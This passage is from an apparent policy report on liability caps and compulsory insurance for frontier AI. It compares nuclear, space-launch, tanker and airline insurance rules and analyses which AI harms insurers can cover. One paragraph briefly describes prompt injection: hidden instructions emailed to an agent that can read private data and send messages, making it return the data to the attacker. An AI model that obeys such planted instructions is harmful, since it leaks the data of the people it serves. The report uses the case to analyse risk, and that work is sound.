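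In exchange for the cap, owners accept a form of strict liability. After a severe release of radiation, they must waive most legal defenses, so victims need only show that the release caused their losses. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in their draft report for the commission, *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), that the site's policy also covers anyone else who contributed to the accident, such as a supplier of faulty parts. Ordinary property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, so there is no dispute over whether they implicitly cover them.

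In 1957 Congress set the cap at $560 million by adding $500 million of government money to the $60 million private insurers were willing to offer, not by estimating accident damage. After 1975 it gradually replaced the government's share with the second layer. Each reactor then owed at most $5 million toward that layer, so the 80th large reactor, licensed in 1982, brought it to $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, the industry could cover the original $560 million by itself, and the government's layer disappeared for large reactors.

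The size of the first layer still depends on how much cover insurers will sell. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the $60 million insurers offered in 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million they offered in 2019. All the growth in cover after inflation has come from reactor owners' promises to pay for one another's accidents.

The worst American nuclear accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, far less than the cap. Of that, $29 million went to expenses such as litigation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that the American cap for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

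For a single reactor, the commission looked at the most extreme accidents in plants' own risk assessments. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) gives the projected losses outside the plant as $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. If required cover were $56.8 billion, today's $16.3 billion would give an adequacy ratio of 29 percent and a gap of $40.5 billion. The commission recommended no increase, reasoning that Congress could provide the rest. That may be a sensible policy, but Congress has promised only to consider paying, which does not count as cover.

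Other countries require much less. In 2019, German law made $2.8 billion of private money available for an accident, Japanese law $1.1 billion and Chinese law $48 million, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The German amount is 58 times the Chinese one. Differences in reactor safety can't explain a gap that large, so politics and what each country's industry can afford must account for much of it.

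### Pricing the damage above the cap

A liability cap saves reactor owners the premium they would otherwise pay for full cover, and economists treat this saving as a subsidy. Excluding the insurer's costs and profit, the subsidy equals the expected damages above the cap. Expected uninsured liability is calculated the same way, with actual cover in place of the cap.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first formal attempt to estimate the subsidy from the liability cap. They used the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They connected these two points with a log-logistic curve, which resembles a Pareto distribution for very large losses, and used the curve to estimate damages between and beyond them.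 They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the $560 million cap, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment with the same title, found that these figures were between four and ten times too high. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents costing less than $160 million in total. In fact the insurers would pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, give the corrected conditions, where *q* is the damage in millions of dollars:

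expected damage from accidents of $1 million to $160 million + 160 × P(*q* > 160) = 0.28

P(*q* > 10,000) = 0.0000008

The first condition sets the insurers' expected payments equal to $280,000 per reactor per year, the part of the premium that pays for claims. The second sets the yearly chance of an accident costing more than $10 billion at 8 in 10 million. Dubin and Rothwell in effect left out the term with 160 in it, so they attributed the whole premium to smaller accidents, which distorted the rest of the curve. Correcting this lowered the subsidy to $13.3 million under the old cap and $2.3 million under the new one.

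Even the corrected figures are doubtful. A log-logistic curve that met both conditions exactly would have a tail index of about 1.24 and would put expected damages above $560 million at less than $70,000 a year, not $13.3 million. The fitting method may explain the difference. Heyes and Liston-Heyes divided one side of each equation by the other, multiplied the two ratios, and looked for a curve that made the product close to 1. But a curve that made the insurers' payments ten times too large and the worst-case probability ten times too small would also pass that test.

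The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, published in 2008, bases its estimate on engineering studies instead of insurance premiums. The office took accident probabilities from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, inferred injuries and property damage from a study of a plant near Philadelphia, and assumed liability of $5 million per death and $2.5 million per injury. Its estimate was about $600,000 per reactor per year, with a liability cap of about $10 billion.

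| Estimate | Cap | Subsidy per reactor per year | Main evidence on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million | Premiums and one worst-case estimate |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million | Same |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million | Same, with the policy terms corrected |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million | Same, with the policy terms corrected |
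| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | $0.6 million | Engineering studies |

The budget office describes an accident that would cause about $500 billion of damage and occur 3 times in every 100 million years. That implies expected damage of $15,000 a year, a fortieth of the office's $600,000 estimate. The office does not explain the difference, but it warns readers not to treat its result as a precise estimate of expected liability.

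The estimates differ partly because a higher cap leaves less damage above it. They also depend heavily on whether they use premiums or engineering studies, because insurers and engineers appeared to disagree about the risk. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) inferred the risk from an average premium of $800,000. If administration took 60 percent of the premium and a serious accident would cost the insurers $35 million on average, the premium implied a 0.9 percent yearly chance of such an accident, at least thirty times the commission's estimate. Either the insurance was very expensive to run or insurers thought reactors were much more dangerous than the regulator did, and the premium alone is not enough to tell which.

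The assumed size of the worst accident mattered even more when Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the same method to a Canadian reactor with a liability cap of C$75 million. Experts disagreed about whether the worst accident would cost C$1 billion or C$100 billion, and whether its yearly probability was closer to 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. Across those scenarios, the estimated subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year. The flaw in the fitting test applies here too, so the range is better evidence of the method's instability than of the subsidy's actual size.

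Anthony Heyes later wrote for the Cato Institute (2002) that his own estimate and the one he had corrected were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". Both assume that the insurer knew the true probabilities when it set the premium, and he thought nobody knew them. He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor producing 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, that is $40 million to $2.4 billion a year. Even the low end is far above his published estimate for the 1988 cap.

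Economists estimating uninsured liability for nuclear power could draw on decades of premiums for a standard policy and a regulator's estimate of the worst case. Neither is available for a frontier AI developer, so estimates of its uninsured liability will probably span a wider range.

### Space launches: the maximum probable loss

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private rocket launches in the United States and sets the required cover for each licensed activity. Analysts consider how the rocket could fail at each point in its flight, where the debris would fall and how many people it could hit. Under the FAA's financial responsibility rules, the maximum probable loss for third parties is the greatest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring. The threshold for government property is 1 in 100,000.

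Suppose a launch has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing at least $80 million in third-party losses, a 1 in 10 million chance of at least $200 million, and a 1 in 100 million chance of at least $2 billion. The maximum probable loss is $200 million, and the $2 billion accident has no effect on it.

According to SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey of insurance rules for readers who work on AI governance, the company must insure against third-party claims up to the maximum probable loss. The required amount is capped at the lower of $500 million and the most that the world market offers at reasonable cost. If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The company is liable for anything above that. Its liability has no overall cap, unlike a reactor owner's, so it could still owe a very large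 uninsured sum.

The probability threshold is strict. A company that made 150 launches a year, each insured exactly to the threshold, would have about a 1 in 67,000 yearly chance of a loss above its cover, compared with 1 in 200 under Europe's capital rules for insurers. But required cover is capped at $500 million, even when meeting the threshold would take more. The amount required also depends on the dollar value assigned to each casualty. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office reported that the FAA was still using $3 million, the figure it had adopted in 1988. At the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per death, the estimated loss from an accident that killed everyone it hit would be almost five times as high.

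The method works because engineers can simulate falling debris and look up how many people live underneath it. For an AI agent, checking a 1 in 10 million threshold would take tens of millions of test runs without a failure, and testers could not be sure they had thought of every way it could fail.

### Tankers and airliners

Shipping and aviation regulators mostly base required cover on something easy to measure, such as the size of the ship or the number of seats on the plane, rather than on probabilities.

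Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, an international treaty on tanker spills, the owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must insure up to a liability limit based on the ship's tonnage. The limit is 4.51 million special drawing rights, an international unit worth about $1.40, for ships of up to 5,000 tons. It rises by 631 units for each additional ton, to a maximum of 89.77 million. Tonnage is a reasonable guide to how much oil a ship can spill, but not to how much damage the oil will do. A separate fund, paid for by companies that receive oil by sea, compensates victims above the shipowner's limit, up to a fixed total.

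Required cover can fall far short of losses. The tanker *Prestige* broke up off northwestern Spain in 2002 and covered hundreds of miles of coast in heavy fuel oil. The rules then in force limited the shipowner's liability to about €22.8 million, and the fund brought the total available to €171.5 million. Spanish courts later put Spain's losses at more than €1.4 billion. The required insurance was therefore less than 2 percent of those losses, and the insurance and the fund together were about 12 percent. Even under today's formula, a ship of that size would need only about $40 million of cover.

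Airlines operating in the United States need third-party cover of at least $300,000 per person and $20 million per aircraft, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, which gives the rules as of 2022. For passengers, the minimum is $300,000 multiplied by three quarters of the number of seats, or $45 million for a 200-seat plane. The passenger minimum therefore varies with the number of people who could die, while the third-party minimum is the same whether a large plane flies over farmland or Manhattan. An airline can set aside its own money instead of buying a policy.

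European law sets the minimum third-party cover according to an aircraft's maximum takeoff weight. A typical short-haul airliner must have 300 million special drawing rights of cover, or about $400 million, which is twenty times the American minimum for the same plane. Neither minimum would have come close to covering the losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001. The American minimum of $20 million per plane would have provided $80 million for the four hijacked planes, while Trout and colleagues estimate property losses at $42 billion in 2026 dollars. The airlines held much more insurance than the law required, and Congress later limited their liability to the amount of that insurance.

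### Trout's nuclear model for frontier AI

Trout's 2024 paper recommends capped liability and compulsory insurance for AI developers, modelled on Price-Anderson. The rules would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the infrastructure affected.

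The developer would be strictly liable for these events, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it. The developer would also be exclusively liable, so victims could not sue the customer who deployed the model. Trout argues that exclusive liability reduces litigation and, by lowering insurers' accumulation risk, lets them commit more money. In the blackout example, the developer would owe all of the strangers' $2.5 billion in compensable damages instead of 40 percent.

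Trout gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory. One is the judgment-proof problem. Another is a version of the winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to invest the most and get furthest ahead. A premium makes that developer pay for the risk as an insurer estimates it. Compulsory cover would also stop the safest developers from leaving the insurance market and driving up premiums for everyone else.

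Trout also expects insurers to make developers safer, though he admits this does not always happen. Competing insurers have little reason to fund safety research that their rivals can use. But catastrophic AI risk would probably force them to pool their money, as nuclear insurers have done through a single association that writes all the liability policies and inspects the plants. He also cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which reactor operators police one another. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal.

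The cap is harder to justify. Trout argues that a developer's liability is limited in practice by what it can pay, so a cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He doubts that a cap much greater than $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks extra liability does little to increase safety spending on very rare disasters, so a higher cap would mainly reduce developers' activity. He offers no calculation for the $200 billion figure.

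The hypothetical developer from earlier has a 1 percent yearly chance of an event, with a minimum loss of $1 billion. Raising its cap from $200 billion to $1 trillion would add roughly $0.8 million a year to its expected damages if the tail index is 1.5, and roughly $9 million if it is 1.1. Trout is probably right that such small sums would do little to improve safety. But they also would not make a large developer cut back its work, unless insurers were so unsure of the expected loss that they charged many times that amount.

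A $200 billion cap would also far exceed any cover insurers have provided for nuclear power. It is 400 times the private cover at an American nuclear site and 12 times the Price-Anderson total. If the law made developers liable for $200 billion but they could buy insurance for only a few billion, most of their liability in the worst accidents would be uninsured. A legislature could avoid this by capping liability at the amount of insurance it requires, as the American SAFETY Act does for makers of approved anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security sets that amount case by case.

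### Are AI models enough like reactors?

Frontier AI is more comparable to the nuclear industry of 1957 than to the nuclear industry today. Insurers in 1957 had almost no accident data but still offered $60 million of cover per site. Like reactor owners, frontier AI developers are few and easy to identify, so a government could license them and require cover, as it does for reactor owners.

However, Price-Anderson puts liability on the company that runs the reactor, not the one that designed it. In AI, the closest equivalent to the reactor's operator is the customer that deploys a model, such as the power company in the blackout. Trout would put all the liability on the developer instead, because developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply and customers have less influence as models become more autonomous. That is a good reason to make the developer pay more, but a weaker reason to exempt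 the customer, since a power company that gives an agent control of its grid can still decide whether to keep a manual override.

Nuclear law also defines an accident fairly clearly. By Dubin and Rothwell's account, owners lose their defenses after a substantial release of radiation that also does enough harm, for example by killing or hospitalizing five people within 30 days. Inspectors can measure radiation around a reactor, which stays in one place. AI accidents could be harder to identify, because a model can run in thousands of companies at once and its failure might appear as a blackout, a theft or a corrupted database. Lawyers could spend years arguing about whether an event "easily could have" been a catastrophe before anyone knew which liability rules applied.

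In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) places nuclear accidents among the simpler risks, although their effects last a long time, and argues that AI can cause many kinds of harm, from defamation to financial crises, often across borders. A victim in one country may have to sue a developer in another over a product that a company in a third country built on the developer's model. An American liability cap and insurance requirement would not settle which court hears the claim or how much that court can award.

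Another weakness is that an AI pool would have few members. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor. Five frontier developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount, and $40 billion each to reach $200 billion. They would owe the money just after an AI catastrophe, when their investors might be leaving. An electric utility, by contrast, can usually keep selling power after an accident at someone else's plant.

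Reactor owners also have more to lose from their own accidents than AI developers do. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid on the public's claims, and the owner also lost the reactor. A developer whose model damages other companies' systems might lose customers and have to withdraw the model, but its data centers would still work. Because its own losses give it less reason to be careful, the design of its liability matters more.

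A shared pool can further weaken its members' reason to invest in safety if they all pay the same amount. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how long reactor owners would wait to install a safety system that regulators had ordered without a deadline. When every owner faced the same $65 million assessment after an accident, the wait was 3.58 years. When owners who had installed the system faced an assessment 30 percent lower, the wait fell to 1.65 years. Those times depend on assumed costs and accident probabilities, but charging safer members less would also encourage safety in a pool of AI developers, if someone could measure which developers were safer.

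## Which AI harms insurers can cover

A law requiring an AI developer to hold $200 billion of liability insurance achieves little if insurers will sell only a fraction of that amount. How much they will sell depends on the risk's insurability, meaning how well it meets the conditions under which insurers can price and bear it. Some AI harms meet those conditions about as well as car crashes do, but others don't meet most of them.

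### Six conditions

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* uses six criteria, condensed from a longer list that Baruch Berliner published in 1982:

1. Chance occurrence: the loss is an accident from the policyholder's point of view.
2. Assessable probability and severity: the insurer can estimate how often losses happen and what they cost.
3. Independent losses: one customer's claim does not make other customers' claims more likely, so good and bad luck average out.
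4. Bounded maximum loss: the worst case has a ceiling.
5. Economic feasibility: some premium is high enough for the insurer and low enough for the buyer.
6. Absence of intent or moral hazard: the policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose, or become much more careless because it is insured.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a Geneva Association finding that generative AI fails three of Berliner's insurability criteria outright and is under strain on five more. CSIS counts nine criteria, which would leave only one that generative AI comfortably meets. But the finding covers the technology as a whole, while insurance policies cover particular losses. Those losses need to be assessed separately, just as a scratched car and a lost airliner would be in transport.

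### Four harms compared

Of the threats in the Frontier paper, hallucination is the closest to a chatbot's defamatory statement, and the paper scores it as meeting all six criteria. It scores a failure at a major model provider as violating three. The paper does not score a faulty agent transaction or a mass-casualty attack, but the same criteria can be applied to both.

| Criterion | Defamatory statement | Faulty agent transaction | Failure of a widely used model | Mass-casualty misuse |
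|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance occurrence | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Assessable probability and severity | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Independent losses | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Bounded maximum loss | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Economic feasibility | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No intent or moral hazard | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A chatbot that answers millions of questions about people will almost certainly defame somebody, but nobody knows whom, or whether that person will sue. Insurers have long covered publishers against libel, so they know roughly what such suits cost, but the size of any one claim is still uncertain. In its complaint, Wolf River Electric attributes $25 million of lost sales in 2024 to Google's false statements, according to *The coverage gap*, but the company is seeking more than four times that. Intent could also become a problem if a developer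 learned that its model was repeating a falsehood and did nothing.

A company's AI purchasing agent might order 10,000 laptops instead of 1,000. The company can cap this kind of loss by limiting what the agent may spend, and an insurer can estimate the error rate from tests. Bloomberg Law lists unauthorized agent transactions among the severe events that insurance may cover. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

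A badly designed agent is a worse risk. If an agent can see private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out, an attacker can email it hidden instructions that make it send the data back. The Frontier paper puts filters at about 95 percent accurate on known attacks. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one succeeded. A loss is then nearly certain, so the sensible response is to remove one of the agent's three abilities before insuring it.

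A failure in a widely used model is an accident for the businesses that depend on it, since they do not control the provider. Providers publish reports on past outages, which give insurers some evidence of how often outages happen. But one failure can cause losses for every customer at once, and the possible total loss grows as more businesses adopt the model.

The last case is someone using a model to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. The attacker, though not the developer, intends the harm, and attackers adapt to safeguards, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse of AI. The attack could lead to claims under life, health and workers' compensation policies as well as the developer's liability policy.

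### What 55 threats and 26 products can show

The Frontier paper examines 26 insurance products: 14 that name AI risks, six ordinary types of policy that might cover AI losses without mentioning AI, and six exclusions. Three people independently used public documents to code each product against each of the 55 threats, 1,430 pairs in all, and settled disagreements by discussion. They coded a pair as affirmative if an insurer's public material named the threat or used wording broad enough to include it.

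For 969 pairs, the threat was irrelevant to the product or the coders found too little evidence. Of the remaining 461, they coded 243 as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. Based on these results, the paper describes four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively insured | Hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive data | Several products claim to cover the threat |
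| Silent | Employees using AI tools without approval | Any cover depends on wording that never mentions AI |
| Actively excluded | Errors in AI-generated building designs | Some insurers refuse the threat, though others may accept it |
| Outside conventional private insurance | Agents with the three unsafe abilities, false claims to investors about AI, failure of a widely used model | The threat strains at least one basic criterion |

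The defamatory statement belongs in the first tier and the model failure in the fourth. The mass-casualty attack would also meet the criteria for the fourth tier. The faulty transaction is harder to place, because an insurer could treat it as a professional error, a cyber incident or a failure of an AI agent. The paper describes only the model failure as a new kind of problem for insurers, because unsafe agents need redesigning and liability insurance has long excluded deliberate deception.

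About 53 percent of the positions in the matrix are affirmative, but that is probably too high. The paper calls the figure an upper bound because the team relied on marketing material and would have found fewer affirmative positions in actual contracts. The team also counted exclusions more cautiously than affirmative positions. It counted Verisk's standard exclusion for generative AI against only three threats, but counted a broader one from the insurer W. R. Berkley against 39. If Verisk's exclusion also counted against 39 threats, and the extra pairs had been blank, the affirmative share would fall to 49 percent.

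An affirmative position does not necessarily represent new cover, either. Many AI policies include risks that existing policies may already have covered, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how* (2026). The matrix also gives every threat equal weight. It counts two closely related ways of tricking an agent separately, while the failure of a widely used model is one row of 55, even though it could cost more than all the others combined.

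Public documents also contain little information about claims. A companion study matched the 55 threats to 3,054 reported incidents and found little relation between cover and how often a threat occurred. Model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, had seven affirmative positions and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative positions. Incident reports are an imperfect check, though, because the news rarely covers a model's gradual loss of accuracy.

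### A thousand policies on one model

The failure of a widely used model is difficult to insure because of accumulation risk. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $10 million a year, whether the policyholders' accidents are independent or all come from one model.

If the accidents are independent, the insurer will usually pay between 4 and 16 claims a year. The chance of more than 19 claims is below 0.5 percent, so $19 million is enough to meet a 1-in-200-year standard. Premiums can cover the expected $10 million in claims, and the insurer needs $9 million of capital for the rest.

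If all 1,000 policyholders depend on one model, there is a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of 1,000 claims. The insurer now needs $1 billion to meet the same standard. Of this, $990 million must come from capital, which is 110 times as much capital for the same expected loss. The table also shows the case where policyholders are divided equally among three models that fail independently. The premiums are based on the assumption that investors want an extra 10 percent a year for putting their capital at risk, and exclude the insurer's other costs.

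| What the 1,000 policyholders depend on | Expected claims ($m) | Claims in a 1-in-200 year ($m) | Capital needed ($m) | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 10 | 19 | 9 | $10,900 |
| Three separate models | 10 | 333 | 323 | $42,300 |
| One model | 10 | 1,000 | 990 | $109,000 |

Few businesses would pay $109,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, so the lack of independence also makes the insurance economically unfeasible.

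A real failure would probably not affect every customer. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Suppose a failure hits only a tenth of the policyholders but is ten times as likely, and happens at most once a year. Expected claims stay at $10 million and the capital needed falls to $90 million, which is still ten times the amount needed for independent accidents.

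### Where accumulation comes from

The businesses that insurers cover are closer to the table's second row than its first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the supply of models, and Trout and colleagues report that three cloud companies provide about 60 percent of the computing and storage that AI agents use. Trout and colleagues also put the share of deployed agents that rely on the three model providers at more than 80 percent, but they list this share among the things nobody systematically tracks, so the figure is only a rough guide to insurers' exposure.

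Failures in other shared technology show how expensive this dependence can be. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, according to Trout. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion.

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause accumulation losses across several types of insurance. The study examined AI incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. It found that misinformation was the most common type of incident, while lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. The incidents an insurer sees most often may therefore not produce its largest claims.

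Trout and colleagues list six sources of their own. Cloud companies, model providers and the makers of popular AI tools are single points of failure. For example, researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. A weakness common to all current AI models could affect the customers of every provider. Agents from different companies could also set off one another's mistakes, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes.

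A change in the law could also make thousands of claims larger without any technical failure. In the blackout example, ending the rule on purely economic loss raised the developer's bill from $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion. If a court ended that rule, similar accidents would cost more under every other policy. Trout and colleagues attribute the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s partly to unexpected changes in legal doctrine.

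Using several providers is less helpful if their models share the same weaknesses. An insurer needs as much capital for three models that always fail together as for one. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that narrow performance tests encourage developers to make models that behave alike. Those tests also do not measure whether failures would hit several policyholders at once.

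### How ambiguity raises premiums

The insurer in these examples knows the chance of a claim is 1 percent. Suppose it instead believes the chance is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 1.5 percent. Expected claims on the 1,000 independent policies are still $10 million, but a mistake about the probability affects every policy, so selling more of them will not average it out. Claims in a 1-in-200 year rise from $19 million to $25 million, and the capital needed rises from $9 million to $15 million. A cautious insurer might price every policy as if the chance were 1.5 percent, which would raise by half the part of the premium that pays for claims.

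Ambiguity matters much more when everyone relies on the same model. If an insurer cannot tell whether the yearly chance of failure is 1 percent or 0.4 percent, it does not know whether a 1-in-200-year standard requires $1 billion in capital or none. It then has to raise the capital or decline the business.

Such doubts are hard to settle with the available data. Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by between 29.7 and 62.2 percent a year, depending on which of four databases he used, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The number of cases would roughly double in three years at the lower rate and quadruple at the higher one. Eling cautions that these figures also reflect changes in reporting and in the use of AI, so an insurer could not use either rate directly to set a price.

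Insurers may also be unable to tell safe customers from dangerous ones. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable frontier models. The results varied widely, apparently because some developers had better safeguards. If a careful company costs an insurer $5,000 a year and a careless one costs $15,000, an insurer that can't tell them apart might charge both $10,000. The careful company then has reason to leave, and the insurer loses money on the careless one. This problem, called adverse selection, can shrink a market even if the average premium was right at first.

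### Insurable at $50 million but not at $50 billion

Munich Re offers a policy that covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. Suppose an insurer sold 1,000 of these policies at the $50 million limit to companies with independent risks, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a full claim. By the same method as before, the insurer would need $450 million of capital and charge each company about $545,000, or 1.1 percent of the limit.

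The insurer would promise to pay up to $50 billion in total. If it promised the same $50 billion to one frontier developer, also with a 1 percent chance of a full claim, it would need $49.5 billion of capital and would charge about $5.45 billion a year, or 10.9 percent of the limit. The developer would pay ten times as much for each dollar of cover because the insurer would have no other policies to spread the risk across.

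Large insurers could reduce that price by using capital that also supports their hurricane or motor insurance, but a $50 billion claim would then leave less money to pay hurricane or motor claims. Insurers absorbed $32.5 billion of losses from the September 11 attacks, according to Trout, but afterwards they refused to keep covering the risk on the same terms.

Estimates of how much insurers can cover vary with the type of loss. *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He was much more worried about a failure in one model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism.

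A developer can still insure the first part of a very large loss. An insurer that has agreed to pay at most $50 million pays the same amount whether the damages are $60 million or $60 billion, so it needs to know how likely an accident is but not how bad the worst one could be. It could even cover a mass-casualty attack with the same limit, as long as it had not sold similar policies to many other companies that the same attack could affect. But if the developer owed $50 billion, the policy would pay only 0.1 percent of that.

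### Can insurers learn to price AI safety?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can price the most significant AI risks well or persuade developers to reduce them. They base this on more than two decades of cyber insurance. Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so early policies mainly covered breaches of personal data, which state laws did require companies to disclose. Insurers later expanded their coverage and collected their own claims data, but attackers changed tactics. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

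Insurers also found it hard to tell which customers were well protected. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had configured its encryption, and mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that improved its security often got no discount. Brokers and customers resisted more intrusive checks, and insurers that demanded them risked losing business to competitors.

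Even a detailed inspection is of limited use if nobody knows which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers' claims files do not always record which protections a company had when it was attacked, partly because lawyers hired by the insurer may not want to create evidence for a later lawsuit. This reduces the customer's liability without making another attack less likely. The same could happen after an AI accident, which would make it harder for injured third parties to prove negligence.

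Trout replies that every new risk begins without claims data, and that insurers can test an AI system much more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. He accepts that the speed of change is a difficulty, but says cyber insurers have begun to overcome a similar one. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Cyber insurance is also profitable, which is good evidence that insurers can set adequate premiums overall. But they could make a profit by charging more and covering less, without making any customer safer.

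Crude premiums could still affect developers' behavior. If an insurer charges according to how much customers use a model, a developer that doubles its deployment pays roughly twice as much. Trout argues that this would discourage excessive activity even if the insurer could not judge the model's safety. But a developer that halved its accident rate would pay the same premium. It would have a reason to deploy less but not to make each deployment safer, so Schwarcz and Wolff's argument still holds for the safety of each deployment.

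Trout's best example of successful pricing is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. He says the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude and the government's was not. But with the 95 reactors now in the American insurance scheme, 1 in 400 would mean a serious incident about every four years, often enough for insurers to discover a large mistake. Insurers would get almost no such feedback on their estimates for an AI catastrophe expected once in a century.

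Both sides want governments to require more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff support California's 2025 law on frontier AI because it requires developers to report risks and safeguards, which could eventually give insurers better data. Trout adds that for insurers to succeed, they should test systems regularly, require customers to meet a strict safety standard and share data on incidents, and lawmakers should make it clearer who is liable. He cites American workplace insurance as an example. In the 1910s, the law made employers responsible for injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

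Trout does not expect ordinary competition to produce enough cover for catastrophes. He thinks that if insurers merely become more aware of the danger, they will exclude it, and the largest developers will insure themselves through captives. He would prefer that the developers form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or that the government require them to buy catastrophe cover from a dedicated pool. A pool for AI catastrophes would have to set its first premiums before it had paid any claims, whereas factory inspectors could learn from thousands of injuries a year.

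## How much cover AI companies and their customers hold

Insurers may be able to absorb a $500 million loss at one company, as Kalinich thought, but how much cover they have sold to any particular AI company is mostly secret. The few published amounts are policy limits, and an insurer can pay much less than the limit after an accident.

### From a policy's limit to actual cover

Suppose an agent built on a developer's model breaks into the network of a hospital group that has never dealt with the developer. The agent deletes records and shuts down systems for a week, and some patients are injured because their treatment is delayed. A court orders the developer to pay $50 million for the injuries and $130 million for lost data and income. The developer has an errors and omissions policy with a limit of $200 million, which is more than the $180 million total.

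The first step is to find the type of insurance, or line, that applies to each part of the claim. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) matches some common AI losses to lines. A crash caused by a self-driving car fits general liability or product liability insurance, and discrimination by a hiring tool fits employment practices or directors and officers insurance. A privacy claim may fit cyber, errors and omissions or general liability insurance. Jones Day is a law firm advising policyholders, so its reading of the policies is fairly optimistic about coverage.

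Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury because insurers designed them for lost data and money, according to a CNBC report relayed in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told CNBC that AI might have played some part, even a small one, in more than 2,000 deaths worldwide by the end of 2026. Many errors and omissions policies exclude bodily injury too. If the developer's policy does, only the $130 million of cover for data and income remains.

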